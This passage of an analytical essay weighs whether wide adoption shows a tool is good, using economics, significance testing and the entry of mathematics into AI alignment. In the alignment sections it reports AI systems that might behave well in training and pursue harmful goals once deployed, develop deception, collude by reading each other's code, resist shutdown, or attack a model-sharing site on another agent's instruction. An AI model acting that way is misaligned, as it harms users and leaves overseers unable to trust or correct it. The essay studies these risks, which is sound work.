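Bradley and Thébault therefore recommend that researchers from both fields work together. They ask modellers to find and justify each idealization in its new setting, and sceptics to wait until somebody has tried this before rejecting the model, since an assumption isn't illegitimate just because its old justification no longer applies. The specialists' judgment isn't always decisive, because their own standards may be poor, or they may have none for judging a mathematical model.

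This advice is sensible, but "wait until somebody has tried" could protect a model from criticism for a very long time. Physicists published the money model in 2000, and researchers have extended it in many directions since. The objection that tax returns record income rather than money could be raised without waiting 20 years. It would be fairer to let modellers explore for as long as they like, but to expect the justification before they use the model to explain real incomes or advise a government.

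Bradley and Thébault also say that these disputes have nothing to do with physicists trying to absorb economics. Using the equations doesn't require that ambition, but a physicist who migrates a model without claiming a common cause may still hope to take over economists' posts. Yakovenko quotes the physicist Joseph McCauley, who predicted that econophysics "will displace economics in both the universities and boardrooms" because what economists teach doesn't work. Yakovenko himself thinks that econophysics may instead become a branch of economics, as game theory did, and that physicists have contributed more by raising new questions than by answering old ones.

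## Whether wide adoption shows that a tool is good

Lazear judges economists' expansion into other fields by whether their analyses influence other scholars, and says it succeeds "only if it passes this test". Physicists had won little influence over economists by 2016, so econophysics had not yet passed the same test, whatever the merits of its models.

That influence can come in two ways. Scholars outside economics may adopt economists' methods, as many lawyers and political scientists have, or economists may replace those scholars or at least compete with them. Lazear thinks economists have succeeded in both ways.

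His "only if" makes influence necessary for success, which leaves open whether influential work is good. But he treats the number and range of successes as evidence of "the power of economics". That inference works only if good tools spread more easily than bad ones.

One of Lazear's own examples shows that a finding can be influential without being sound. In 1975 Isaac Ehrlich applied Becker's theory of crime to the death penalty and found that it strongly deterred murder. Lazear reports that people have used this finding to support capital punishment. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed more than three decades of such studies and concluded that they don't show whether the death penalty raises the murder rate, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

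### Eight times as many citations

Lazear relies on Landes and Posner (1993) for evidence of the influence of economics on law. They counted how often law journals cited particular economists associated with the economic analysis of law. The total rose almost eightfold, from 283 between 1976 and 1980 to 2,227 between 1986 and 1990.

This rise in citations is good evidence that legal scholars had come to notice these economists, but a raw count also rises when journals grow. If law journals published one and a half times as many articles in the later period, and each article cited twice as many works, total citations would have tripled, and the economists' share would have grown about 2.6 times rather than eight.

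The count also depends on which names researchers choose. If they pick people who are famous at the end of a period, the count will nearly always rise, because most of those people were once unknown. If they follow people who are already famous, it can fall. Leiter Reports' *15 Most-Cited Faculty in Law & Economics* (2016), a list from a philosophy blog, covers citations to American law professors from 2010 to 2014, and Leiter Reports (2024) covers 2019 to 2023. The same four people head both lists, but their combined total fell from 6,270 to 4,740. Younger scholars may have taken some of their place, so the drop doesn't mean that the field shrank by a quarter.

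A count also doesn't separate agreement from criticism. Lazear mentions a survey by two sociologists, James Baron and Michael Hannan, of how economics had affected their discipline. Most of the attention went to human capital theory, which treats education and training as investments, and to critiques of it. Lazear reasonably takes this literature as a sign of influence. But by the same reasoning, a sociologist's refutation of human capital theory would add to the theory's success.

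A tool that legal scholars widely adopt may have much less influence on the courts. In *Does law and economics help decide cases?*, Clarke and Kozinski ranked articles by how often judges cite them. Coase's "The Problem of Social Cost" is by far the most cited paper among legal academics, but judges cite it much less than papers on legal doctrine that scholars have mostly ignored. Citation counts may understate economists' influence on judges, who can use an idea without citing anyone.

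### What adopters have to gain

An economist should ask what people gain by adopting a tool. Scholars need publications, jobs and grants, and a tool can help them get these whether or not the explanations it produces are true.

Akerlof (2020) argued in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* that economics rewards "hard" work over "soft" work, so economists neglect important topics that are difficult to approach in a hard way. Akerlof (2017) called this a multi-tasking problem in a talk, *Sins of Omission*. For example, teachers who are paid for test results will spend less time on whatever the tests leave out.

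Suppose a young economist has time for one paper. A tidy formal model of a minor question has a 60 percent chance of acceptance, and a messy study of a question ten times as important has a 20 percent chance. The tidy model is better for the economist's career, even though the messy study would add more to knowledge on average. If a hundred economists choose the tidy model, they will publish about sixty papers that use the tool, and it will look successful.

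Akerlof is best known for a 1970 paper on markets where buyers can't judge quality. If buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they will pay only an average price, and the owners of good cars may not sell. A law school that hires an economist may have a similar difficulty, because few of its lawyers can tell whether a model's assumptions are harmless, so they may have to rely on the reputation of economics as a whole. This makes the popularity of hard methods weaker evidence of their quality, though they may still give good answers to the questions economists do ask.

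Stigler's explanation is less about careers. He thought economic theory had spread because it had become abstract, and he added that abstraction had moved it further from the facts of economic life, which did economics some harm. If he was right, a theory might spread partly because it contains few claims that specialists in the new field could disprove.

### Prestige and patronage

Amadae gives a political explanation for the spread of game theory. Most economists ignored the theory for about three decades after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published its founding book in 1944. During that time, researchers, mainly at the RAND Corporation, developed it for military strategy. Amadae argues that the prestige of those who worked on nuclear deterrence made the theory attractive to scholars in other fields.

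If political scientists and evolutionary biologists were using game theory before most economists were, they can't have been responding to its record in economics, because it hardly had one. Using wide adoption as a market test would then mean wrongly crediting economists with spreading a tool that they had themselves taken from elsewhere.

Amadae also cites Michael Desch, who studied international relations research from 1980 to 2012. Formal and quantitative models grew to about half of the work in the leading journals, which in his judgment became almost useless to policy makers. Usefulness to policy makers is only one measure of research, and it may have fallen for other reasons. But scholars in this field clearly kept adopting the tools without much evidence that foreign policy makers found them helpful.

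However, Cold War patronage can't explain all of economics imperialism. Foka-Kavalieraki (2025), in *A Tale of Two Rationalities*, distinguishes the mathematical tradition that the military funded from the more empirical tradition at Chicago, where Becker worked. Small foundations and businessmen who favoured free markets paid for the Chicago work. The two groups had little to do with each other and were sometimes openly hostile.

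Patrons can also hold back a good idea. In 1963 Coase wrote a report for RAND proposing that the government sell radio frequencies by auction. RAND suppressed it, according to Foka-Kavalieraki, and it remained unpublished for about thirty years. The American government began auctioning frequencies in 1994. Anyone who applied the market test to the report in 1980 would have judged it a failure.

### What other disciplines cite

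Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2020), in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?*, provide much better evidence than a count of famous names. They studied citations between economics and sixteen other disciplines from 1970 to 2015. They defined each discipline as a set of journals, starting from one or two leading journals and adding those that the leading ones cited most. They then measured the share of a discipline's citations that went to economics:

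share = Σ wⱼsⱼ

Here sⱼ is the share of journal j's citations that go to economics, and wⱼ is the journal's weight, which depends on how often the discipline's leading journals cite it. Suppose sociology had only two journals, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the first gave 8 percent of its citations to economics and the second gave 4 percent, the share for sociology would be 7 percent. That share would stay the same if both journals doubled in size, so journal growth doesn't distort the measure.

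They also trained a computer program to sort about 137,000 economics papers into theory, empirical work and econometrics (the study of statistical methods for economics). In a check on 100 papers, its labels matched those of human readers about 80 percent of the time, nearly as often as the readers agreed with each other.

| Citing discipline | Share of its citations going to economics | What it mostly cites |
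|---|---|---|
| Finance | Over 40% in the 1970s, just under 30% since the 1980s | About half empirical work |
| Sociology | Between 5% and 10% in recent years, after several periods of growth | Empirical work (80%) |
| Operations research | Doubled from the late 1990s, to about 13% | Theory |
| Public health | Almost nothing at first, about 2% by 2015 | Empirical work |
| Psychology | More than doubled from the early 2000s, to just over 1% | Empirical work, by a small margin |
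| Computer science | Almost nothing before 1990, about 1% in the 2000s | Theory |

Economics was the most cited social science in seven of the sixteen disciplines and tied for first in two more. So Lazear was right that economists influence other fields, and their influence has grown in many of them since he wrote.

But he credited this influence to maximization, equilibrium and efficiency, which is harder to reconcile with what outsiders cite. By 2015, nearly 70 percent of the citations from other social sciences went to empirical papers. In political science, the empirical share rose from about 40 percent in the 1990s to over 60 percent. Angrist and colleagues suggest that outsiders find papers without formal models easier to read and are more willing to trust results that depend less on theoretical assumptions about behaviour.

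These results call for caution because the empirical group includes papers that combine a model with data, and statistical methods are portable formal tools too. Joshua Angrist had also already argued that better research designs had made empirical economics more credible, so he would have expected this pattern. Citations can't show whether outsiders came to trust these papers more or just found them easier to use.

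The same data allow a rough check on whether social scientists cite economics papers for their journals' prestige. An economics journal is more central the more closely its citations tie it to the journals economists cite most, and social scientists cite papers in central journals more often. But when Angrist and colleagues compared papers that economists had cited equally often, social scientists favoured the ones in less central journals. One would expect the opposite if they were mainly borrowing the prestige of famous journals. They seem to choose at least partly by subject, though a paper that economists cite often has a prestige of its own.

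Finance is Lazear's best example of economists replacing other scholars, yet the share of its citations that goes to economics has fallen. Economists who publish in finance journals are counted as finance scholars, so when they cite each other's work there, those citations don't count toward economics. Citations between disciplines can therefore measure Lazear's first route to success but not his second, the replacement of other scholars.

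### A tool that nearly everyone misused

Psychologists adopted significance testing far more completely than lawyers adopted economics. The statistician Ronald Fisher popularized these tests in the 1920s while working on agricultural experiments. A researcher assumes that there is no effect and calculates how often chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as the actual one. For example, a fair coin tossed 100 times has about a 3.5 percent chance of landing on the same side 61 or more times. By convention, researchers call a result significant if this probability is below 5 percent.

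A significance test uses the same calculation for data on fertilizer as for data on memory, and researchers can carry it out without a theory of either. It also gives journal editors a simple rule for deciding what to publish. Theodore Sterling found that about four in five articles in four psychology journals from the mid-1950s used significance tests, and 97 percent of those reported a significant result.

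Many researchers took the 3.5 percent to be the probability that the coin is fair. But that probability also depends on how common unfair coins are. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their experiments are large enough to detect half of the true ones. They will get 50 significant results from true hypotheses and 45 from false ones (5 percent of 900). If journals publish only significant results, nearly half of the published findings will be false, even though every calculation is correct.

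In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported repeating 100 published studies. Significant effects appeared in 97 percent of the original studies and 36 percent of the repeats. Some of the repeats may have missed real effects, but the gap is very large.

Fisher's mathematics was sound, and his test is useful to researchers who run large enough experiments and also report the ones that fail. Its popularity was evidence that it helped psychologists publish, but not that they drew the right conclusions from it.

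### Survival as evidence

Defenders of economics can reply that its tools have survived decades of hostile criticism. Amadae accepts Steve Clarke and Adrian Walsh's point that the burden of proof is on the critics. Scholars presumably have reasons for adopting a theory, so anyone who calls it bad should explain why it succeeded.

A tool's survival is some evidence that it is good, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often bad tools survive. Suppose a tool is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good one has an 80 percent chance of still being in use after forty years. If a bad one has a 40 percent chance, survival raises the probability that the tool is good from 50 to 67 percent. If a bad one has only a 10 percent chance, survival raises it to 89 percent.

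Bad tools are more likely to survive where people face few consequences for using them. Psychologists had heard the main objections to their use of significance tests by the 1960s, but most carried on for another fifty years. Their careers didn't suffer when a finding was false, because hardly anyone repeated the experiment.

A tool's survival is better evidence that it is good when mistakes hurt the people who chose it. Computer scientists who study advertising auctions are among the heaviest users of economic theory, and a company that sells advertising this way loses money if it designs the auction badly. If the company keeps a design for years after trying others, that is a good reason to think the design works. It is a weaker reason to think that bidders maximize anything, since the design might work for some other reason, and it is not evidence about whether the same theory explains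 marriage.

Adoption by sceptical specialists is also evidence that a tool is good. Sociologists know a great deal about work and families, and they often reject the assumption that people maximize. When they rely on an economist's findings about wages, they probably have a better reason than fashion. But their reliance is much stronger evidence for the findings than for the theory behind them.

Replacement is the weakest evidence of the three. When business schools replaced their earlier finance professors with economists, they showed which kind of teacher they preferred. Finding out whether the economists explained banks and markets better would require comparing both groups' claims about them with what happened.

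## The argument over bringing mathematics to AI alignment

In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, including in situations that did not come up in training. He organized the paper by field of mathematics, so that a logician or a geometer can turn straight to the part that uses their tools. He wrote the problems for readers with no experience of AI safety.

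Economists who moved into law and sociology could point to their record of studying markets. The mathematicians Levine addresses have a long record in mathematics, but people still dispute whether their tools can show what a trained AI system will do. Some critics object, much as Coase did, that the tools suit the newcomers better than they suit the subject.

### Why passing tests may not be enough

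Most current AI systems are neural networks, functions with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. Training gradually adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples, and engineers then test the network on examples they left out of training.

A well-known experiment shows what such a test can miss. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to move right, not to reach the coin, and the difference appeared only when the coin was somewhere else. If testers had run 3,000 fresh levels with the coin in its usual place and the agent had collected it every time, they could have been 95 percent confident that it would fail on fewer than one such level in a thousand. But they would have learned nothing about levels with the coin on the left.

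More tests of the same kind don't help, because many different rules can pass all of them. Ten yes-or-no facts can describe 1,024 situations. If engineers check a system in 1,000 of these, more than 16 million rules fit every result but differ from one another in the remaining 24. A language model has vastly more possible inputs, so engineers can check only a tiny share of them.

AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the same point about training. The training examples determine a network's behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs. Its behaviour on other inputs depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies it gets from its architecture, training method and the order of its data.

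Testers should move the coin, as an engineer could reply, because doing so can reveal the problem. But they may not think of every change that matters, and they can't safely stage some situations, such as giving an AI system control of a power grid. The worst case AISI describes is a system that behaves well throughout training and pursues harmful goals once deployed.

These are good reasons to want something besides tests, but weaker reasons to expect mathematics to provide it. A theorem about new situations also needs assumptions about what the network has learned, and somebody has to check those assumptions on a real network.

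### What Levine asks mathematicians to do

Levine names three properties that a safe AI system should have. It is *legible* if people can understand how it represents concepts internally. It is *steerable* if simple interventions while it runs change its behaviour in predictable ways. It is *cooperative* if its interactions with people and other AI systems turn out well for humanity. He chose dry terms because he thinks mathematicians could, with great effort, define and measure them. He admits that many safety researchers feel something essential is missing, and that some use words like "love".

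Present systems fall well short on the first two. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents tried to hack Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The investigators relied on text the agents had produced while reasoning, but newer models can increasingly reason without producing any. The usual way to steer a model is to add a fixed set of numbers to its internal state, which is often unreliable.

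Levine divides the making of an AI system into five stages and illustrates them with a tool for proving inequalities.

| Stage | In the example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Define | The tool returns a checkable proof or answers "unknown" | It proves a weaker statement than the user meant |
| Measure | Builders count how many benchmark statements it proves in a fixed time | The benchmark is full of short, routine problems |
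| Train | Builders show it many proofs | The proofs rarely include awkward cases, such as a zero denominator |
| Test | Builders try it on inequalities they held back | These have the same form as the training examples |
| Deploy | Mathematicians ask it for results they need | Failures send the builders back to an earlier stage |

He places mathematicians mainly at the first two stages, alongside philosophers, economists and others. Machine-learning researchers often concentrate on training and testing, and engineers on deployment, so they rely on others to define success. For example, a company may intend its recommendation system to benefit users but leave "benefit" undefined. If it measures time spent on the platform instead, content that makes people angry or addicted will score well.

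Lazear had specialists identify the issues and newcomers answer them. Levine puts the newcomers at the start, which gives them more influence than it may seem, because everyone at the later stages works towards whatever the newcomers define. His own example also shows the limits of what a mathematician can contribute, since the company can't find out what benefits its users by proving a theorem, and users may disagree about it. Levine grants that what AI ought to do, and who decides, are questions for philosophy, ethics, economics and politics.

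### Two programs that trust each other

Levine has a better example of what mathematics can add. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect in the Nash equilibrium, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But AI systems are programs, and programs can read each other's code before they choose. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can achieve mutual cooperation, but it defects if the other program's code has even one extra space.

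A more flexible program, called FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each seems to have to wait for the other.

1. If a proof of S exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so S is true.
2. The formal system in which the FairBots search for proofs can itself prove step 1.
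3. By Löb's theorem, any such system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
4. A proof of S therefore exists, so both FairBots find it and cooperate.

As long as the formal system proves only truths about such programs, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting against it. Few people would have guessed this result, and testing programs against one another would not have explained it. It also reveals the danger that AI systems that can read each other's code might collude against the people they work for.

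### Theory's early lead and its sponsors

Bringing mathematics to AI alignment would partly be a return to the field's earlier approach. In the early 2010s, AI safety was almost synonymous with mathematical work on hypothetical agents. This area is now called *agent foundations* and draws on theorems about expected utility and power-seeking. After language models succeeded, much of the field turned to studying them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, once the leading advocate of agent foundations, said that powerful AI would come too soon for such research to have much effect.

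David Manheim called this conclusion premature in 2023. He pointed out that many language-model researchers were studying problems theorists had identified years earlier. He thought powerful AI might take longer than expected, especially if governments slowed it down, and that methods that worked on systems about as capable as people might fail on much more capable ones. He also argued that theory would not take needed resources from other work, since money was no longer the main constraint and the people best at mathematics were not always as good at experiments.

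Manheim conceded that agent foundations was unlikely to make AI safe within a few years. His strongest argument is about people, and it restates Lazear's principle of comparative advantage. His argument from earlier influence supports less than it seems to, because theorists can identify a danger without proving any theorem about it. That influence is a reason to listen to people who think hard about future systems, including some mathematicians.

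Theorists have since found an official sponsor in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose Alignment Project invites outside researchers to work on a published list of problems. AISI wants theory that would let engineers predict during training when a network is likely to develop a tendency to deceive, so that they could intervene before it did harm.

In the agenda, AISI acknowledges a "significant gap" between how engineers train networks and the models theorists use. For example, engineers train on small random batches of data, which adds noise to every step, and AISI asks whether the noise matters or is merely a by-product of saving computation. It wants either reasonable assurance that leaving out such details is harmless or a theory that includes them. Bradley and Thébault similarly ask modellers to justify each idealization again in its new field.

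### Theorems about the wrong objects

FairBot is a short program that people designed so they could prove things about it. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, and even someone who can read them all can't prove that the model will cooperate. FairBot is also allowed to search through proofs of any length. The mathematician Andrew Critch studied a version that stops at a fixed length. Two copies of it cooperate if the limit is high enough, but nobody knows how high that is for an actual pair of programs. Levine fairly calls the theorem a proof of concept.

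He also describes a tool that applies more closely to trained networks. Researchers think a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. In two dimensions, five concepts can point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring concepts are active at once, reading the first gives 1.31 instead of 1, which is tolerable if few concepts are active at a time.

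*Compressed sensing*, a theory that mathematicians developed for recovering signals from few measurements, helps explain how this could work. If at most s of m possible concepts are active at once, a network can store them so that someone can recover them exactly, using a number of dimensions roughly proportional to

s log(m/s).

With 20 active at once, going from a million possible concepts to a billion requires only about 64 percent more dimensions.

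But the theorem assumes that whoever reads the signal already knows the directions. Researchers studying a trained network don't, so they have to infer both the directions and which concepts are active. Other theorems show when this problem has only one solution, but they assume that concepts appear in well-mixed combinations, and in real networks some concepts tend to appear together. If "Paris" and "Eiffel Tower" were always active together and equally strongly, researchers would see only the sum of their directions, and any two directions with the same sum would fit equally well.

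Levine openly acknowledges this failure of the assumption and poses it as an open problem. The example also shows why newcomers need help from people who have studied the internals of neural networks. A mathematician who knew only compressed sensing would have no reason to suspect that concepts appear together.

In one alignment proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person who couldn't answer it alone judges between them. Theorists have used game theory to try to prove that honesty wins in equilibrium. AISI notes that such a guarantee holds only if training brings the systems close enough to that equilibrium. Economists will recognize this difficulty from Hotelling's model, which predicts where sellers will locate only if they settle into equilibrium.

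Some guarantees for debate also allow a small share of errors. If honest answers win in 99.9 percent of cases, a system that answers a million questions will get about a thousand wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for homework but not where a single error could cause a disaster. AISI asks for ways to limit what a system can do in the cases the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Problems that suit the solver

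Coase suspected economists of looking for fields where they could have some success. Critics of alignment theory suspect something similar, which they call "streetlighting", after the man who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there.

Levine advises mathematicians to choose a problem in language they already find familiar and reduce it to the simplest interesting case. One of his problems puts the coin game in one dimension and asks when a very small network will learn to go right instead of to the coin. For a linear policy, the simplest kind, there is already a theorem that the answer depends on how the designer encodes the positions as numbers, not on the network's random starting point. For nonlinear networks, the question is open even with two hidden units.

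This result suggests that engineers could try training the same network with two encodings, though it doesn't show what a large network would do. A simple case is much more useful if it leads to a test like this than if the next paper only generalizes the theorem.

In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, a theorist explains choosing theory despite thinking that one more person would do more good by helping to slow AI down. The writer thinks the difference is too small to outweigh a comparative advantage in theorizing, and hopes that others will take care of policy. This may be a sensible way for one person to choose a career, but if everyone reasoned like this, the number of people working on each problem would depend on their talents, not on how important the problem is.

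### The exchange over agent foundations

The sharpest public dispute over these objections took place in August 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) described a field that studies a real phenomenon, agents, almost entirely with mathematics. Altair saw no use for experiments in his own work and compared suggesting them to asking why he hadn't soldered a prototype.

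Altair had two main reasons for favoring theory over experiments. First, the powerful agents he wanted to understand didn't exist and would be too dangerous to build as a test, and existing AI models didn't display what he was studying. Second, he thought theorists already had enough information and needed to understand it better. Alan Turing, for example, worked out what computers in general can do before anyone built a modern one. Altair accepted that researchers in other parts of AI safety can learn from experiments, because they ask different questions.

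An anonymous commenter who didn't work on AI safety replied to the original post. The commenter noted that two kinds of partial agent are available for study, people and current AI models, and asked why a theory of agents that applies to neither would apply to the first powerful systems. The commenter also thought Turing's success was a poor guide. Computation turned out to have a simple mathematical description, but many things that make intuitive sense do not, and people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest.

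Another commenter, aysja, replied by listing ideas that began with thought experiments or mathematics, from Galileo's relativity to Turing machines. The commenter added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a few great successes can justify a method that usually fails. The critic responded that these ideas succeeded only after scientists had tested and repaired them.

Both can be right, because finding a concept and showing that it fits the world are different tasks. Altair moved towards this position in a later reply, where he explained that by "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with reality. He worried constantly about whether his assumptions were realistic and intended to apply his theory once it made strong claims, but after more than three years it did not yet make any. Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, which physicists can't test with present equipment.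 Altair said he was aiming at testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and Showell asked him for examples.

The critic had also quoted Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who once contrasted astronomers with sociologists. Ngo had written that simple mathematical laws work for planets, but that someone looking for equally simple laws of human happiness might spend a long time on increasingly elegant equations. Ngo replied in the discussion that he had changed his mind and now thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He gave little reason for the change in that discussion, so it is hard to know how much weight it deserves.

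One part of Altair's case has weakened since. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, according to Levine, the agents got their goal from another AI agent, not from a person. A theory of what goals are, and of how one agent adopts them from another, should now be relevant to events that researchers can study, although the AIs involved may not be agents in the full sense that interests Altair.

A later discussion on the same forum, *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, contains a contrast similar to the sociologists' one between clean models and dirty hands. One participant wrote that if the only options were useless "castles in the sky" or "playing in the mud", people should shelve the whole enterprise. The person who replied ranked regulating superintelligence far above both kinds of research.

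### Is the territory occupied?

On Mäki's definition, mathematicians would be imperialists if they tried to explain facts that another discipline considers its own to explain. That is hard to establish for agent foundations. Altair and Elizabeth note that people often call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning its researchers don't yet agree on which methods solve its problems. According to *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a reply to Altair's post, they haven't even settled what kind of field it is.

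The experimental side of alignment is better established, but it hardly excludes mathematics, because machine learning is already mathematical. If any group was displaced, it was the theorists, who dominated the field before language models. Levine worries more that mathematicians will stay away. He thinks they marginalized themselves by treating cryptography and statistics as other people's subjects, and he hopes they won't do the same with AI safety.

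Even if no discipline has a settled claim to a field, some people in it may know things that newcomers don't. Those who train and test models know which methods are fragile, which measurements mislead and which tricks make training work. But AISI lists standard practices, such as certain batch sizes and ways of normalizing a network's internal values, that engineers rely on without a good theory of why they work. AISI also complains that when a model fails in a new situation, most explanations are stories that people make up afterwards.

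Alignment specialists have less authority over explanations than sociologists or lawyers have in their own fields. A teacher in Haifa might have been able to tell an economist why parents came on time, but an engineer often can't tell a mathematician why a network behaves as it does, and so can't say when that behavior will stop. Alignment specialists are still the best people to ask which assumptions are false.

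Theorists can also check assumptions more easily in alignment than in economics. Economists can't rerun a country's history with a different tax, but a researcher who wants to know whether noise in training matters can train two small networks, one with the noise and one without. Theorists can therefore more easily justify an idealization again when they bring it to alignment, and they have less excuse for not trying. Tests on the largest models cost far more, and nobody can test systems that don't exist yet.

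Engineers can also change a network to suit a theory, whereas economists can't change parents to suit theirs. One of Levine's problems is to find how much performance a network would lose if its designers trained it to keep its concepts further apart, so that people could read them more easily. Such training might make an assumption that is false of today's networks true of later ones. This gives theorists an advantage like the one they have in advertising auctions, where a company builds the market itself. But a developer has to accept any loss in performance, and Levine himself describes how competition pushes people towards technology they don't understand.

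### When proofs become cheap

Levine's invitation appeared in September 2026, and the value of a mathematician's main skill changed within weeks. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimated very roughly in *On mass-produced math* that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) describes AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems and reports that they, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

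If proofs are easy to produce, mathematicians should be able to contribute more by choosing definitions and checking that they fit. Some evidence from mathematics supports this. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. But as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A checker guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that is the statement they wanted.

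The formal statement of one major result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, was easy to check against the intended claim because it is nine lines long and uses a definition of the function from Lean's standard library. Alignment researchers have no standard definition of "steerable" or "honest" to import, so a valid proof that a system is "honest" could be about some property other than honesty.

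People also did much work on the problems before AI systems solved them. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each for a public list. Computers could check a proof, but Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions to rank its open problems by significance, as its *About FrontierMath* explains.

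There is also substantial evidence against the inference, some of it from Levine's own paper. In July 2026 the AI model Fable produced about 200 pages of open problems for Levine in one night. He had another model, Sol, check whether they were really open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and those that passed became the starting point for his public list. Sol also found a gap in Critch's published proof about programs that search for proofs of limited length. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and Lean has since checked a version of the theorem. So AI systems had already begun to choose problems and question assumptions.

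AI systems can also carry a tool from one subject to another. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a favourite trick in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a geometric object with one from a different branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that AI systems' ability to translate proofs into formal language was changing mathematics. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a mathematician said that AI would very soon be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians now do. Choosing definitions may therefore not remain a scarce skill for long.

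Sol's audit nevertheless went no further than plausible relevance. To find out whether a definition fits trained networks, someone has to train networks and measure them. AI systems may do much of that work too, but a better theorem-prover doesn't remove the need for it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI models too. In alignment, leaving these to AI would mean trusting AI systems to judge whether AI systems are safe, and people had hoped the theory would justify that trust.

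Making theorems easier to prove could worsen the problem critics complain about. Suppose one proposed definition in twenty fits trained networks, and a theorist who used to prove one theorem a year can now prove 200. About ten of them will be relevant, and nothing in the proofs will show which. When someone asked in 2023 whether language models might speed up this research, Manheim had a different worry. He expected them to help the people making AI more powerful at least as much as they helped this research, and thought that would be a net loss.

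But the same abundance makes robustness analysis much faster. Economists needed years of rival papers to learn which of Krugman's assumptions affected where industry gathers. A theorist can now ask an AI system to try deriving a result with each assumption removed in turn, and may have many of the answers by the next morning. The theorist should then check the assumptions that proved necessary with the people who train networks.

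## Theorems about ideal agents and what they say about real ones

Alignment researchers were borrowing from economics long before Levine invited mathematicians to join them. For more than fifteen years, many have argued that a sufficiently advanced AI system will act as if it maximizes expected utility, because otherwise it would throw away things it values. Aumann defended utility maximization by pointing to how many things it unifies. Alignment researchers also need it to predict what a machine will do when somebody tries to switch it off.

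### Four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They showed that one can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X |
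| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Independence | If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when Z happens otherwise |
| Continuity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse |

Suppose a delivery robot would rather deliver a parcel in one hour than in two, and would rather take two hours than lose it. If the robot satisfies the axioms, it is indifferent between the two-hour delivery and some gamble on the other two outcomes, say an 80 percent chance of delivery in one hour and a 20 percent chance of losing the parcel. If we give one-hour delivery a utility of 1 and losing the parcel a utility of 0, two-hour delivery has a utility of 0.8. An even chance of the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility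 of 0.5, so the robot will choose the two-hour delivery over that gamble. These numbers only summarize the robot's preferences, and it need not calculate them.

The theorem is not in dispute, but it applies to agents that already satisfy the axioms. It does not imply that a clever machine will satisfy them.

### From avoiding losses to maximizing utility

Researchers used trades that leave an agent worse off to connect the axioms with intelligence. Suppose an agent prefers Rome to Paris, Oslo to Rome and Paris to Oslo, and will pay $1 to move to a city it prefers. It can start in Paris, move to Rome, then Oslo, then back to Paris, and end up where it started with $3 less. This is a *money pump*, and we can reasonably expect a very capable agent to avoid one.

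Writers on AI safety generalized from such cases. An agent follows a *dominated strategy* if another available strategy would be better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The writers argued that theorems show any agent is liable to follow such a strategy unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. They concluded that advanced AI systems will act like utility maximizers, because these systems won't follow dominated strategies. They usually went on to predict that such systems would pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down.

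Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the theorems these writers cited and found that none supports the first step. Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, or in two similar ones, Savage's and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but only those that come from inconsistent beliefs. For example, someone who is 60 percent sure that it will rain and 60 percent sure that it won't might pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one paying $1 if it rains and the other $1 if it doesn't. They lose 20 cents whatever happens. This is a reason to have consistent probabilities, but it puts no limits on what the person wants.

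The complete class theorem comes closest, because it links avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

### A gap between two options

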